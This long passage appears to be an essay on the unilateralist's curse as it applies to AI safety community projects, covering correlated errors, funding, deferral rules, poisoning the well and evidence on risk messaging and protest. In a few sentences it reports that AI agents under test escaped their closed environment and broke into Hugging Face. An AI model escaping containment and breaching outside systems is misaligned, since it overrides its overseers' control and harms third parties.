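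Nobody knows how strongly errors correlate among people who could start AI safety projects, but researchers have measured the correlation among language models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied groups that accept a proposal if at least a certain number of members approve it. If one approval is enough, their setup is the unilateralist's curse with correlated errors. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models accepting or rejecting factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. The average error correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. The errors in repeated answers from the same model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00.

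If human founders were as alike as those different models, a group of five would start the harmful initiative 38 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because Li and Hai could check each vote against a known answer, which nobody has for a proposed youth camp or outreach campaign. But different language models learn from overlapping text, and regular readers of the same few forums also take in much of the same material, so the readers' errors are unlikely to be independent.

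People who watch each other may also converge without new evidence. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) analyses agents who each have private information and repeatedly choose between actions while observing one another's choices. If one agent has always taken the action that suits a particular state of the world, the others think that state more probable and become more likely to take the same action. When all of them start out wrong, each one's mistake helps keep the others wrong. In a community of potential founders, everybody may hold back from a good project because everybody else is holding back.

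A founder counting objections should also consider whether the objectors reached their views independently. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that 90 percent of a population takes its opinions on some subject from a single guru. Acting in line with the guru then looks like acting with majority consent, even if the other 10 percent reached the opposite view from many different starting points. The commenter contrasts this with the approach of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock looks for forecasters who don't usually correlate with each other and gives extra weight to their agreement. If twenty organisers oppose a translation because they have all read Todd's essay, their opposition should count for more than one person's opinion only to the extent that they checked his arguments.

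Although regular forum readers tend to make correlated errors, the curse can still arise from people who don't read the forums. A newcomer who learned about AI risk from a film or a social media account is less likely to share the regulars' errors, and also less likely to have heard the usual objections. In a group of fifteen people with strongly correlated errors and five outsiders, the outsiders account for much of the chance that someone makes an unusual misjudgement. They may also have ideas that the regulars have all missed.

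### What a funder adds

Many community projects need money as well as a founder, so a harmful project usually goes ahead only if both a founder and a funder misjudge it. Suppose five founders consider a plan worth −1, and any founder who likes it must get a grant from a funder who estimates its value independently. With one funder, requiring a grant lowers the chance that the plan goes ahead from 58 percent to 9 percent. If the founder can apply to three funders and needs only one to agree, the chance is 23 percent, and with ten funders it is 48 percent. Most of the protection is then gone, because the plan needs only the most optimistic funder's approval, just as it needs only the most optimistic founder to pursue it.

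The calculation probably overstates how much protection a funder provides, because funders get much of their information from the application, which is written by the person with the highest opinion of the plan. A persuasive founder passes on to the funder some of their own error in judging the plan. If the funder made exactly the same error as the founder, the funder would approve every plan the founder liked. Funders do better if they learn about the plan from someone other than the founder.

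Grants also differ from the model because donors can choose how much to give. Some people in effective altruism argue that the curse therefore doesn't apply to donations at all. If a project needs $400,000 and each interested donor will give at most $50,000, at least eight must support it, so the most optimistic donor cannot start it alone. This argument works for large organisations but is weakest for the small grants that pay for community projects. One person's approval is often enough for these projects, because one grant may fund a whole pilot, and a group that meets in a borrowed room may need no grant at all.

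### Whether different projects count as one initiative

*Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* (Zhang 2020) collects short posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, where members have long argued over how to frame the curse. One serious objection to applying the model to community projects is that no two projects are the same. Two outreach campaigns may differ in message, staff and audience, and so in their effects, just as tame and wild rabbits had different effects in Australia. If each project is unique, then N, the number of people who could have started it, is 1, and the number of other founders is irrelevant.

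The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose that twenty founders each have a different plan, that half of the plans are worth +1 and half −1, and that each founder acts on any positive estimate. On average, founders go ahead with 84 percent of the good plans and 16 percent of the bad ones, for a total gain of about 6.8. Forty founders would produce twice as much. If all twenty founders instead consider the same initiative, which is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the average gain is only 0.02 per initiative.

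In a field where each founder has a different plan, more founders are an advantage as long as the good plans outweigh the bad ones, but different plans don't make the field safe. Five founders with separate plans worth −1 each start 0.8 of them on average. If the damage adds up, the expected loss is 0.8, compared with 0.58 for five founders who share one plan. A founder with a unique plan also can't treat other people's inaction as evidence against it, because nobody else has considered that exact plan.

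The curse can apply to projects that differ in almost every respect, as long as they share the effect that matters. A legislator who hears three different alarming predictions from three different campaigns, none of which comes true, may stop listening to anyone on the subject. For the field, the relevant initiative is making a confident prediction to that legislator, and any of the campaigns can do that. The same reasoning applies to a first translation, because whichever version spreads first may settle what the main concepts are called, even though two translators will write different sentences. It applies much less to reading groups, since a bad discussion at one university has little effect on another.

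A similar bias can affect a project that only one founder has considered. If one person considers ten different ideas, each truly worth −1, and makes an independent error about each, the chance that at least one looks good is 82 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of ten people likes a single such idea. Statisticians call the tendency to overrate the best-looking of several options the optimizer's curse. A founder who has picked the most exciting of ten plans learns little from the fact that others haven't tried it, and should check that plan more carefully than the other nine. If six other groups have turned down a campaign, though, a founder who wants to run it should first find out why.

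## Ways to correct for the curse

A founder who asks those six groups for their reasons is already doing part of what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Their principle of conformity asks each person to be just cautious enough that, if everyone followed it, the group would start neither too many initiatives nor too few. Someone who is the only person able to start a project doesn't need to change anything. The principle also applies to people who can block an action alone. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that every other member supports, so it should hesitate when its objection concerns the common good.

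People can comply with the principle by sharing what they know and deliberating, by discounting their own estimates, or by leaving the decision to someone else while still disagreeing.

### Sharing information

Suppose the five agents who face an initiative worth −1 share their estimates and act on the average. Their errors partly cancel, so the chance that they go ahead falls from 58 percent to about 1 percent. The average also rejects an initiative worth +1 only about 1 percent of the time. However, pooling can't remove an error that all five share. If half of the variance in their errors came from a common source, the average would still be wrong 10 percent of the time.

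The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they all know each other's conclusions and all know that they know them. Real people start from different beliefs, and Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often survive thorough briefing and discussion. Discussion also takes time, and people considering the same project may not know of one another. Discussion can also be dangerous in itself, as when a scientist wonders whether to reveal how to make a virus spread through the air. Community projects seldom carry that danger. For example, a founder can describe a planned summer camp to twenty people without harming anyone.

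Criticism from others helps even if it doesn't lead to agreement. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful action. If their own staff and some outsiders searched every plan for flaws, and this cut the error rate to an assumed 3 percent, the chance that all ten judge correctly would rise from 35 percent to 74 percent. The essay also suggests bargaining. For example, if one organisation wants to start a mass movement and another wants to lobby legislators, each may think the other's plan would ruin its own. Both can then agree to drop their plans for a quieter approach that each ranks second.

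### Discounting one's own estimate

Founders who can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse by estimating their project's value as if everyone else had judged against it. This is the relevant estimate because a founder's decision changes the outcome only when nobody else acts. It is usually lower than the founder's first estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of an initiative's value should be before the agent acts. They assume that the true values of possible initiatives follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in agents' estimates are independent and follow the same curve. Every agent knows both curves and the number of agents, N, and uses the same threshold, T. An initiative worth V then goes ahead with probability 1 − F(T − V)^N, where F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x. Multiplying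 this probability by V and averaging over all possible values gives the expected benefit of a threshold. The threshold with the highest expected benefit is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

With four agents and a threshold of 1, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. But the chance that nobody starts an initiative worth +1 rises from under 0.1 percent to 6 percent, and for one worth +0.5 it rises from 1 percent to 23 percent. The worthwhile projects that this rule prevents are therefore mostly good but not outstanding.

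The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the average initiative were worth +1 instead of zero, the threshold for four agents would fall from 1 to about 0.55, so people who think that most community projects are sound should discount less. Shared errors, which weaken the curse, also lower the threshold. No founder can express the estimated value of a translation or a youth camp in standard deviations, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method may typically be infeasible. A founder can still apply the general lesson by asking for stronger evidence when more people could have started the project.

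*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* also concludes that a founder who turns out to be alone in acting is probably more error-prone than average, since people differ in how often they misjudge, and may also run the project worse than others would have. It adds that acting long before anyone else is evidence of acting too early. A founder who would launch a campaign three years ahead of everybody else should worry about this much more than one who would be a month ahead.

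### Deferring in action

Bostrom and colleagues sum up the remaining approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A founder can still believe a project is good but let the group, or one person in it, decide whether it happens. Their deliberately silly example is a rule that only the tallest person able to start an initiative may decide. This removes the bias because one person is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it, but that person may still judge badly.

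They suggest three more plausible rules. The simplest is to follow existing laws or customs that already prevent people from acting alone. For example, after two studies that some people feared would help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse. If no such institution exists, people can create a procedure, normally a majority vote among those able to act, and follow the result. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines. If people can't communicate at all, each can imagine a majority vote and go ahead only if it would favour the project. This works less well when people overestimate how many others share their views, but it still restrains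 the most optimistic if they realise they are unusually optimistic.

The table compares the methods for five agents with independent errors.

| Rule | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | under 0.1% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold (about 1.1) | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
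| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

No institution licenses AI safety courses or video channels, so founders of community projects can rarely rely on existing rules. They can only hold an informal vote or imagine how one would turn out.

### Why rational agents would not act on their own signal

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects to the common description of the curse as something that happens to altruists in general. It accepts the original formula but points out that the agents in it never consider what the others' behaviour implies. It uses Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of jury voting to work out what fully rational agents would do.

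The post's model is simpler than the bell-curve model. An initiative is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each agent receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and the initiative goes ahead if at least one agent acts. All the agents want the right outcome, but they can't communicate. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent could improve the result by changing only their own strategy.

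Suppose that every agent acts if their signal is favourable and otherwise refrains. An agent with a favourable signal can reason as follows:

- If somebody else acts, my choice makes no difference.
- If nobody else acts, all the others must have had unfavourable signals.
- My choice therefore matters only when mine is the one favourable signal.

With three agents and p = 0.75, an initiative with one favourable signal and two unfavourable ones has a 25 percent chance of being good. With fifteen agents, one favourable signal and fourteen unfavourable ones put the odds against it at about 1.6 million to one. The agent with the favourable signal would do better to refrain, so it is not an equilibrium for every agent to act on their own signal.

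Never acting is not an equilibrium either. If the others would refrain whatever their signals, their inaction gives no evidence about the initiative, and an agent with a favourable signal has a 75 percent chance of being right and should act. In the post's equilibrium, which lies between these extremes, agents with unfavourable signals refrain. Agents with favourable signals act only some of the time, at a rate where the evidence from everyone else's inaction exactly cancels the evidence from their own signal. They randomise instead of using a higher threshold because the signals are only favourable or unfavourable and don't vary in strength.

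For fifteen agents whose signals are 75 percent accurate, the rate of acting on a favourable signal is about 14.5 percent. If the initiative is harmful, each agent has a 25 percent chance of a favourable signal, so each acts with probability 0.25 × 0.145, or 0.036, and at least one launches the initiative 43 percent of the time. If the initiative is good, each acts with probability 0.75 × 0.145, or 0.109, and nobody launches it 18 percent of the time. Agents who simply followed their signals would launch the harmful initiative 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^15) and almost never miss the good one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, whether the initiative is harmful or good.

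Rational agents who can't talk to each other thus avoid the near certainty of a mistake but still do badly. Fifteen of them are wrong about 30 percent of the time on average, whereas a single agent who followed one signal would be wrong 25 percent of the time. They would do better to appoint one agent in advance to decide, which is also an equilibrium. Adding more agents hardly changes the error rates, which settle at 42 percent for launching a harmful initiative and 19 percent for missing a good one. How bad each kind of mistake is matters far more. If launching a harmful initiative is a little over twice as bad as missing a good one (a ratio of seven to three), the fifteen agents launch the harmful one only 12 percent of the time but miss the good one 67 percent of the time.

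The post acknowledges that Bostrom and colleagues had already made many of these points. Their 2013 working paper has a similar example with red and green lights, in which agents who see a green light should act on it only sometimes, and less often as the group grows. The post also suggests that they went too far in writing that the curse is lifted for rational agents, but that remark was about agents who know one another's conclusions, and the fifteen silent agents don't. The main disagreement is that Bostrom and colleagues think few real people reason this way, while the post suggests that many might.

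### Who should count as a voter

A majority vote does well in both models, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues begin with the people able to undertake the initiative, mainly because they are often easy to identify. That group excludes people who can no longer act because they had earlier judged the idea to be bad, like the legislative aide who stopped keeping up contacts. It may also exclude almost everyone who would bear the consequences. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, but millions of others who would be affected are opposed, it seems wrong to limit the vote to those three. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including anyone competent to judge, and excluding anyone who wants a vote but intends to ignore the result.

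They use the case of Daniel Ellsberg to show how much depends on which group one imagines voting. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that a leak would not serve the common good. If he had imagined a vote among the people able to leak the papers, he would have kept them secret. A vote among the American public might have gone the other way. The 2013 working paper adds that deference within a group can strengthen people who are already powerful. For example, a criminal cartel would last longer if each boss deferred to the others about whether to leave.

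Outsiders may not know enough to vote, and sometimes informing them would mean taking the very action being voted on. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew what the insiders know. This is hard, and a founder can easily imagine that informed outsiders would agree with them. Most plans for community projects are not secret, so the founder can ask real people instead.

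It seems better to let the type of harm a community project could cause decide who votes on it than to rely on experts in the field. Experts know what others have tried, and a public blunder would hurt their own work, but many of them rely on the same sources, and they may dislike a newcomer's plan for reasons unrelated to harm. For a first translation, the most important voters are native speakers who would have to use its vocabulary for years, because few English-speaking funders could tell that a proposed term sounds like the name of a computer game. For a campaign aimed at legislators, the most important voters are people who will have to deal with the same legislators afterwards. A reading group doesn't warrant polling the wider field.

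### Whether people correct on their own

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites two studies as evidence that people often reason well in these situations. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) studied juries that had to be unanimous, where one juror can prevent a conviction just as one founder can start a project. According to the post, individual jurors did take this power into account, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms bidding in American federal auctions were impressively rational. Neither study is strong evidence about founders, because bidders pay for their own mistakes and jurors know how many others are voting.

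*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments testing the curse, with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with 847 more. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios, and in others, members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could make something happen had the same goal but different information about whether it would serve that goal.

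They found two opposing tendencies. People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible if things went badly, which sometimes led them to hold back from something that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility reduced this excess.

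Baldava's *Unilateralist* recreates one of the games as a computer simulation, made for a course at the Santa Fe Institute. One of two boxes contains a prize, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private clue, is told its chance of being right (51 to 100 percent), and decides how strong a clue must be before insisting. The best threshold is about 74 percent for a group of three, 89 percent for ten and 96 percent for forty. In Baldava's approximation of the human data, people playing for one cent required about 76 percent in a group of three and 77 percent in a group of forty. A one-dollar prize raised both figures by about four percentage points. These numbers are second-hand, but they are consistent with the published summary. People in small groups were about right or slightly too cautious, while those in large groups hardly adjusted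 for group size.

If founders behave in the same way, a small circle of professionals considering a risky campaign may already be cautious enough. Projects that hundreds of people could start would be more dangerous, because few of those people would think to account for how many others could start the same project.

### What a founder can do

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the most detailed practical advice. It recommends more vetting as the stakes rise, from a little for someone running a few university events to a lot for someone seeking a major change in government policy. Armstrong adds that how cautious an individual needs to be depends on what happens later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to find such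 problems. A course that begins with a small pilot has some of the same protection, unlike a message that millions of people see on the first day.

A founder should consult people who know the audience, people who could have started the project but didn't, and at least one person who gets their information from different sources than the rest. 80,000 Hours advises giving more weight to a record of good judgement than to credentials. It also distinguishes a person's impression, which is what seems true to them, from their all-things-considered view, which takes others' opinions into account. Founders should form their own impressions, because otherwise they add nothing to the group's knowledge, but they should base risky decisions on their all-things-considered view.

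What founders ask their advisers matters as much as which advisers they choose. 80,000 Hours warns founders not to confuse "this won't achieve much" with "this will do harm". Many people will be unexcited by any given project, which is little reason to drop it. Founders should therefore ask advisers whether they expect harm, how it would happen and how sure they are.

When a founder has asked people directly whether they see serious harm in a project, their silence is weak evidence in its favour. Suppose the founder and four advisers are each right 75 percent of the time, and half of the advisers who expect harm would say so. If none of the four objects, the founder's confidence should rise from 75 percent to 92 percent. If only one in ten of those who expect harm would object, it should rise only to 79 percent. Founders can make silence more informative by asking people who are willing to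 be blunt and by giving them an easy way to object.

80,000 Hours also advises founders to consult informed people, try to reach a shared view, and abandon the project if a significant minority still thinks it would do significant harm. This is stricter than a majority vote. If fifteen people are each right 75 percent of the time and five objections are enough to stop a project, they would almost never let a harmful project through, but they would also stop 31 percent of the good ones. If good and harmful plans are equally common, the rule is better than a majority vote only when a harmful project does at least 17 times as much damage as a good one does good. In practice the rule is somewhat milder, because an objector must still expect significant harm after hearing the founder's reasons. It suits a first translation or a campaign to change the law, but it would stop too many reading groups.

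A founder who isn't sure which case applies can often start with a version that is easy to undo. A translator can show one chapter to twenty native speakers before publishing the book, and a new course can run for one term without publicity. The founder then gets feedback from people who have seen the project itself, and can stop before it affects anyone else.

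## Poisoning the well for later efforts

Poisoning the well means making an audience less receptive to later, better efforts on the same subject. An early effort can do this without offending anyone. A founder who runs a pilot learns how the project affects the people who attend it, but not how it affects their response to the next founder who approaches them.

80,000 Hours imagines a founder who pitches a new idea to every millionaire donor likely to be interested, without having thought through the objections. The donors find the founder naive and become less willing to meet anyone with a similar plan. As an invented example, suppose there are twenty donors, each with a 10 percent chance of funding any sound proposal. If three sound proposals reach them over the following year, they will make six grants on average. Now suppose the naive founder reaches them first, persuades one donor, and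 lowers the chance for each later proposal to 7 percent. The next three founders will then receive an average of 4.2 grants between them. The naive founder has raised money and may consider the pitches a success. Nobody notices the 1.8 missing grants, because a donor's refusal to meet looks much the same whatever the reason.

The expected loss is the product of the audience's size, the number of later efforts that reach the audience before the effect fades, the fall in each person's chance of responding, and the value of a response. If any of these is close to zero, so is the loss. A dull talk to people whom nobody else was going to approach wastes their evening but does not harm later efforts. The same talk to a parliamentary committee that ten better-prepared groups hope to address could do a lot of harm if the members remember it.

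### First impressions, party lines and false alarms

Most people will only ever give a subject like AI risk a few minutes of attention, so the first thing they hear about it may be most of what they ever learn. 80,000 Hours adds that journalists often draw on earlier coverage, which keeps early descriptions in circulation. It gives its own history as an example. When it was new, it promoted earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It thought this was a good option but wasn't confident it was the best, and it took the easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still believe earning to give is its top recommendation.

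Weak work can also worsen an opinion that somebody has already formed. According to 80,000 Hours, people tend to judge a subject by how good a typical example of it is. A CV with five papers in leading journals can therefore impress more than one with the same five papers and ten unpublishable ones.

The story of earning to give is good evidence that a first impression can last for years. It is weaker evidence for being suspicious of newcomers, since the message came from some of the best-informed people in the movement, and screening outsiders would not have stopped it. 80,000 Hours also tells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit plummeted, but after miscommunications and quarrels his colleagues came to see him as a crank and gave up the practice for decades. His manner may have spoiled the reception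 of a correct idea supported by data, but it is impossible to know whether a more tactful man would have convinced the doctors of the 1840s.

Political association can turn even people who know the subject well against it, because of who else supports it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to the field, warns that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party will turn against it, as happened with American climate policy. A campaign could bring this about by working only with one party's legislators, or by tying AI risk to a list of unrelated demands. The other party's legislators would then refuse to work with later campaigners, however good their proposals.

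This doesn't seem to have happened yet. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. But wording already matters. In American focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservatives grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as government testing of AI systems, but were more wary of "more regulation" as a concept, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). A campaigner who starts by calling for more regulation may sound partisan to people who would have agreed to most of the specific rules.

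Warnings can also damage a field's credibility if the danger doesn't arrive, and confident predictions with near dates do by far the most damage. Suppose an audience thinks a warner is equally likely to have the odds right or to be describing a danger that doesn't exist. If the warner gave a 90 percent chance of disaster within three years and none occurs in that time, the audience should then put only a 9 percent chance on the warner having had the odds right. If the warner gave a 5 percent chance, the audience should lower its estimate only from 50 to 49 percent. Ten separate 5 percent warnings, none followed by a disaster, should lower it only to 37 percent.

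Real audiences are less forgiving than this. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, mostly about the fear of looking alarmist, with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. Those who would have to warn society under their own names rated their likelihood of doing so at 4.56 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but smaller harm. They had some reason to worry, because a sample of judges and lawyers thought a warning less justifiable when the danger had not materialised. People who said in their warning that the risk was unlikely but worth preparing for lost less trust.

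These results concern blame for the person who warned. The studies don't test whether the audience then discounts a better-founded warning from someone else, which is what poisoning the well requires. Research on weather warnings comes closer, but its results conflict. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood prediction, cites a questionnaire survey in which people's view of a warning system's accuracy correlated with their trust in the weather agency and their stated response to warnings. It also cites many studies that treat the cry-wolf effect as a myth, and calls the effect's existence debatable.

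Fear of blame also counteracts the unilateralist's curse by keeping people quiet. Caviola and colleagues found that participants were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. The first person to speak therefore needs the most courage, and may also influence the audience most.

### Whether the field is still fragile

80,000 Hours calls an area a "fragile field" if one person's mistakes can set back everyone else who works on the problem. It considers global health relatively safe because that field is enormous and widely accepted as legitimate, and its results can often be measured. It says policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends. Its reasons are that people dispute the problem's legitimacy, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure,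 and a key goal is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests.

It also lists six situations in which it expects most accidental harm. By 2026 they fit AI safety unevenly.

The first is a field without an existing reputation or direction. AI safety no longer fits that description among officials. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about catastrophic risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. A minister's adviser who gets a clumsy briefing can compare it with all of this.

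The public has had much less contact with the field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. It describes this as a change of strategy for a movement that had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on elite institutions. For many of those viewers, the collaboration may have been the first serious account of the risk they had seen, so first impressions are still forming, and a single video can now shape a great many of them at once.

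The second situation, poor feedback, persists because nobody can observe whether a campaign has lowered the chance of human extinction. Campaigners can at least test their messages now, and some dangers have become visible. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People on every side of the argument can examine the incident.

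80,000 Hours also expects trouble where experts disagree, the problem is hard to measure, and people judge it by who is involved. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. Alarmed and relaxed listeners can both find an expert who agrees with them, so the choice of messenger matters a good deal. In the first round of the Engagious focus groups, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

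Opponents can also use one group's mistake to discredit everybody, and this danger has grown. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. Ten years ago a foolish remark by a local organiser might have gone unnoticed because nobody was paid to look for it. The fifth situation, work with sensitive information, applies to people who study biological weapons or cyberattacks and hardly at all to a reading group.

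The last is less obvious. If a field is doing unexpectedly well, a random shock is more likely to set it back than to help it. That may have been true of AI safety at some point, but it doesn't describe AI policy in 2026 well. The same LessWrong post cites a stalled AI bill in Britain, delayed and slimmed-down provisions in the EU's AI Act, and American federal policy that has removed barriers for industry. When things are going badly, the reverse is true, and an unusual project has more room to help.

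AI safety is no longer so fragile that one small project could permanently set its reputation. A bad talk by a student organiser now competes for attention with newspaper front pages and statements by company heads. The field is still fragile with some audiences, including people new to the subject in countries or professions that few advocates have reached, and legislators who might stop being willing to work across party lines. Small-grant funders who treat every public-facing project as dangerous are relying on a view of the field that was more accurate when it was smaller.

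### Experiments on AI risk messages

Critics of the AI safety field have long argued that talk of extinction makes people less receptive to warnings about the harm AI does now through bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Each participant read five headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none.

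The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after the correction, but this effect disappeared in the third experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. So an alarming message about one risk does not seem to reduce concern about another, at least in the same sitting.

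Alarming messages may still be weak. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They offer three explanations:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth.
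- They engage little with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

The researchers work in campaigning and communications and base their proposed strategy on this result, so some independent confirmation would help. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that may provide it. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran the preregistered randomised trial in March 2026. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14.

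A score of 14 means that the message moved few people, not that it made them harder to move later. The result matters more for what it implies about founders' judgment. Trippenbach and colleagues note that members of the AI safety community are unusual in that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. A founder who judges a campaign by their own reaction will probably overrate it, and colleagues from the same community will tend to make the same mistake.

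The clearest sign of a poisoned well would be a fall in public concern while warnings multiplied. The LessWrong post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, write that concern about such scenarios was holding steady at about 60 percent in various polls. The reported fall may come from comparing different questions. Even a real fall could have other causes, such as growing familiarity with chatbots.

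Focus groups in 2026 suggest that a failed warning need not permanently stop people from taking later ones seriously. Engagious held one round in late July and another in August, with conservative and liberal men and women who used a dial to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe rested on the warnings of company heads. In the second, an account of the Hugging Face incident replaced those warnings, and catastrophic risk became plausible to people who had previously regarded it as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident. The design can't show whether the incident caused the change, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to versions. Still, conservatives as a group had heard such warnings for years without believing them, and one real event was apparently enough to make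 them listen.

### Protests and the radical flank

Many of the worries about poisoning the well concern protesters. *Don't associate AI safety with activism* argues that a decent share of the population now considers activists harmful by default. On this view, each demonstration about AI leads onlookers to associate the subject with causes they already dislike.

Most published experiments on protest concern climate change, and their results are milder than this. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* describes a survey in which 46 percent of respondents said that tactics such as blocking traffic lowered their support for action on climate change, while 13 percent said the tactics raised it. Yet prompting some respondents to think about such protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. People who say a protest has put them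 off a cause may mostly be expressing dislike of the protesters.

Experiments from 2025 support that reading. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests raised people's concern about climate change and their intention to act, compared with moderate protests. Support fell only for the activists who used disruptive tactics. Nylund, one of the researchers, was surprised, because in earlier studies of other movements, extreme protest had also reduced support for the cause. Vandeweerdt reports a more realistic test in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. Reading them had mixed but mainly positive effects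 on a fairly representative group of British adults, though the results are preliminary.

Some people argue that a contested message helps moderate ones. *Explaining the Joke*, a defence of campaigning for a pause in AI development, claims that fringe groups shift the range of opinions that politicians treat as respectable, which gives moderates more room. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites Erik Hoel, who wrote in 2023 that the right response to climate change in 1970 was activism rather than a foolproof plan, and that AI safety advocates should learn from that example.

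The best-known evidence comes from Just Stop Oil, a British group whose members disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. During the campaign, the share of the population supporting Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil identified more strongly with Friends of the Earth, but they were no more likely to support climate policies, and there were signs of polarisation.

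Evidence from larger, peaceful protests is stronger. Several researchers have used rain as a natural experiment, since it keeps marchers at home for reasons unrelated to local politics. By comparing wet and dry places, they found that Tea Party rallies, Earth Day events and Black Lives Matter marches shifted outcomes in the direction the protesters wanted.

Whether this carries over to AI probably depends on what the audience already knows. Half of Britain supported Friends of the Earth before the M25 protests, so people could compare it with the protesters and prefer the milder group. Few people could name a moderate AI safety organisation. If they first hear about the subject through a protest, they may take the protesters for the whole field. PauseAI is the largest international group campaigning about extinction, and its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.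 That is too few to give most of the country any impression.

The moderates may not need much help from a radical flank either. In the first round of the Engagious groups, participants supported six policies, including mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If such proposals are already acceptable, a radical flank does little to help them. A failed argument about extinction also doesn't seem to reduce support for them much.

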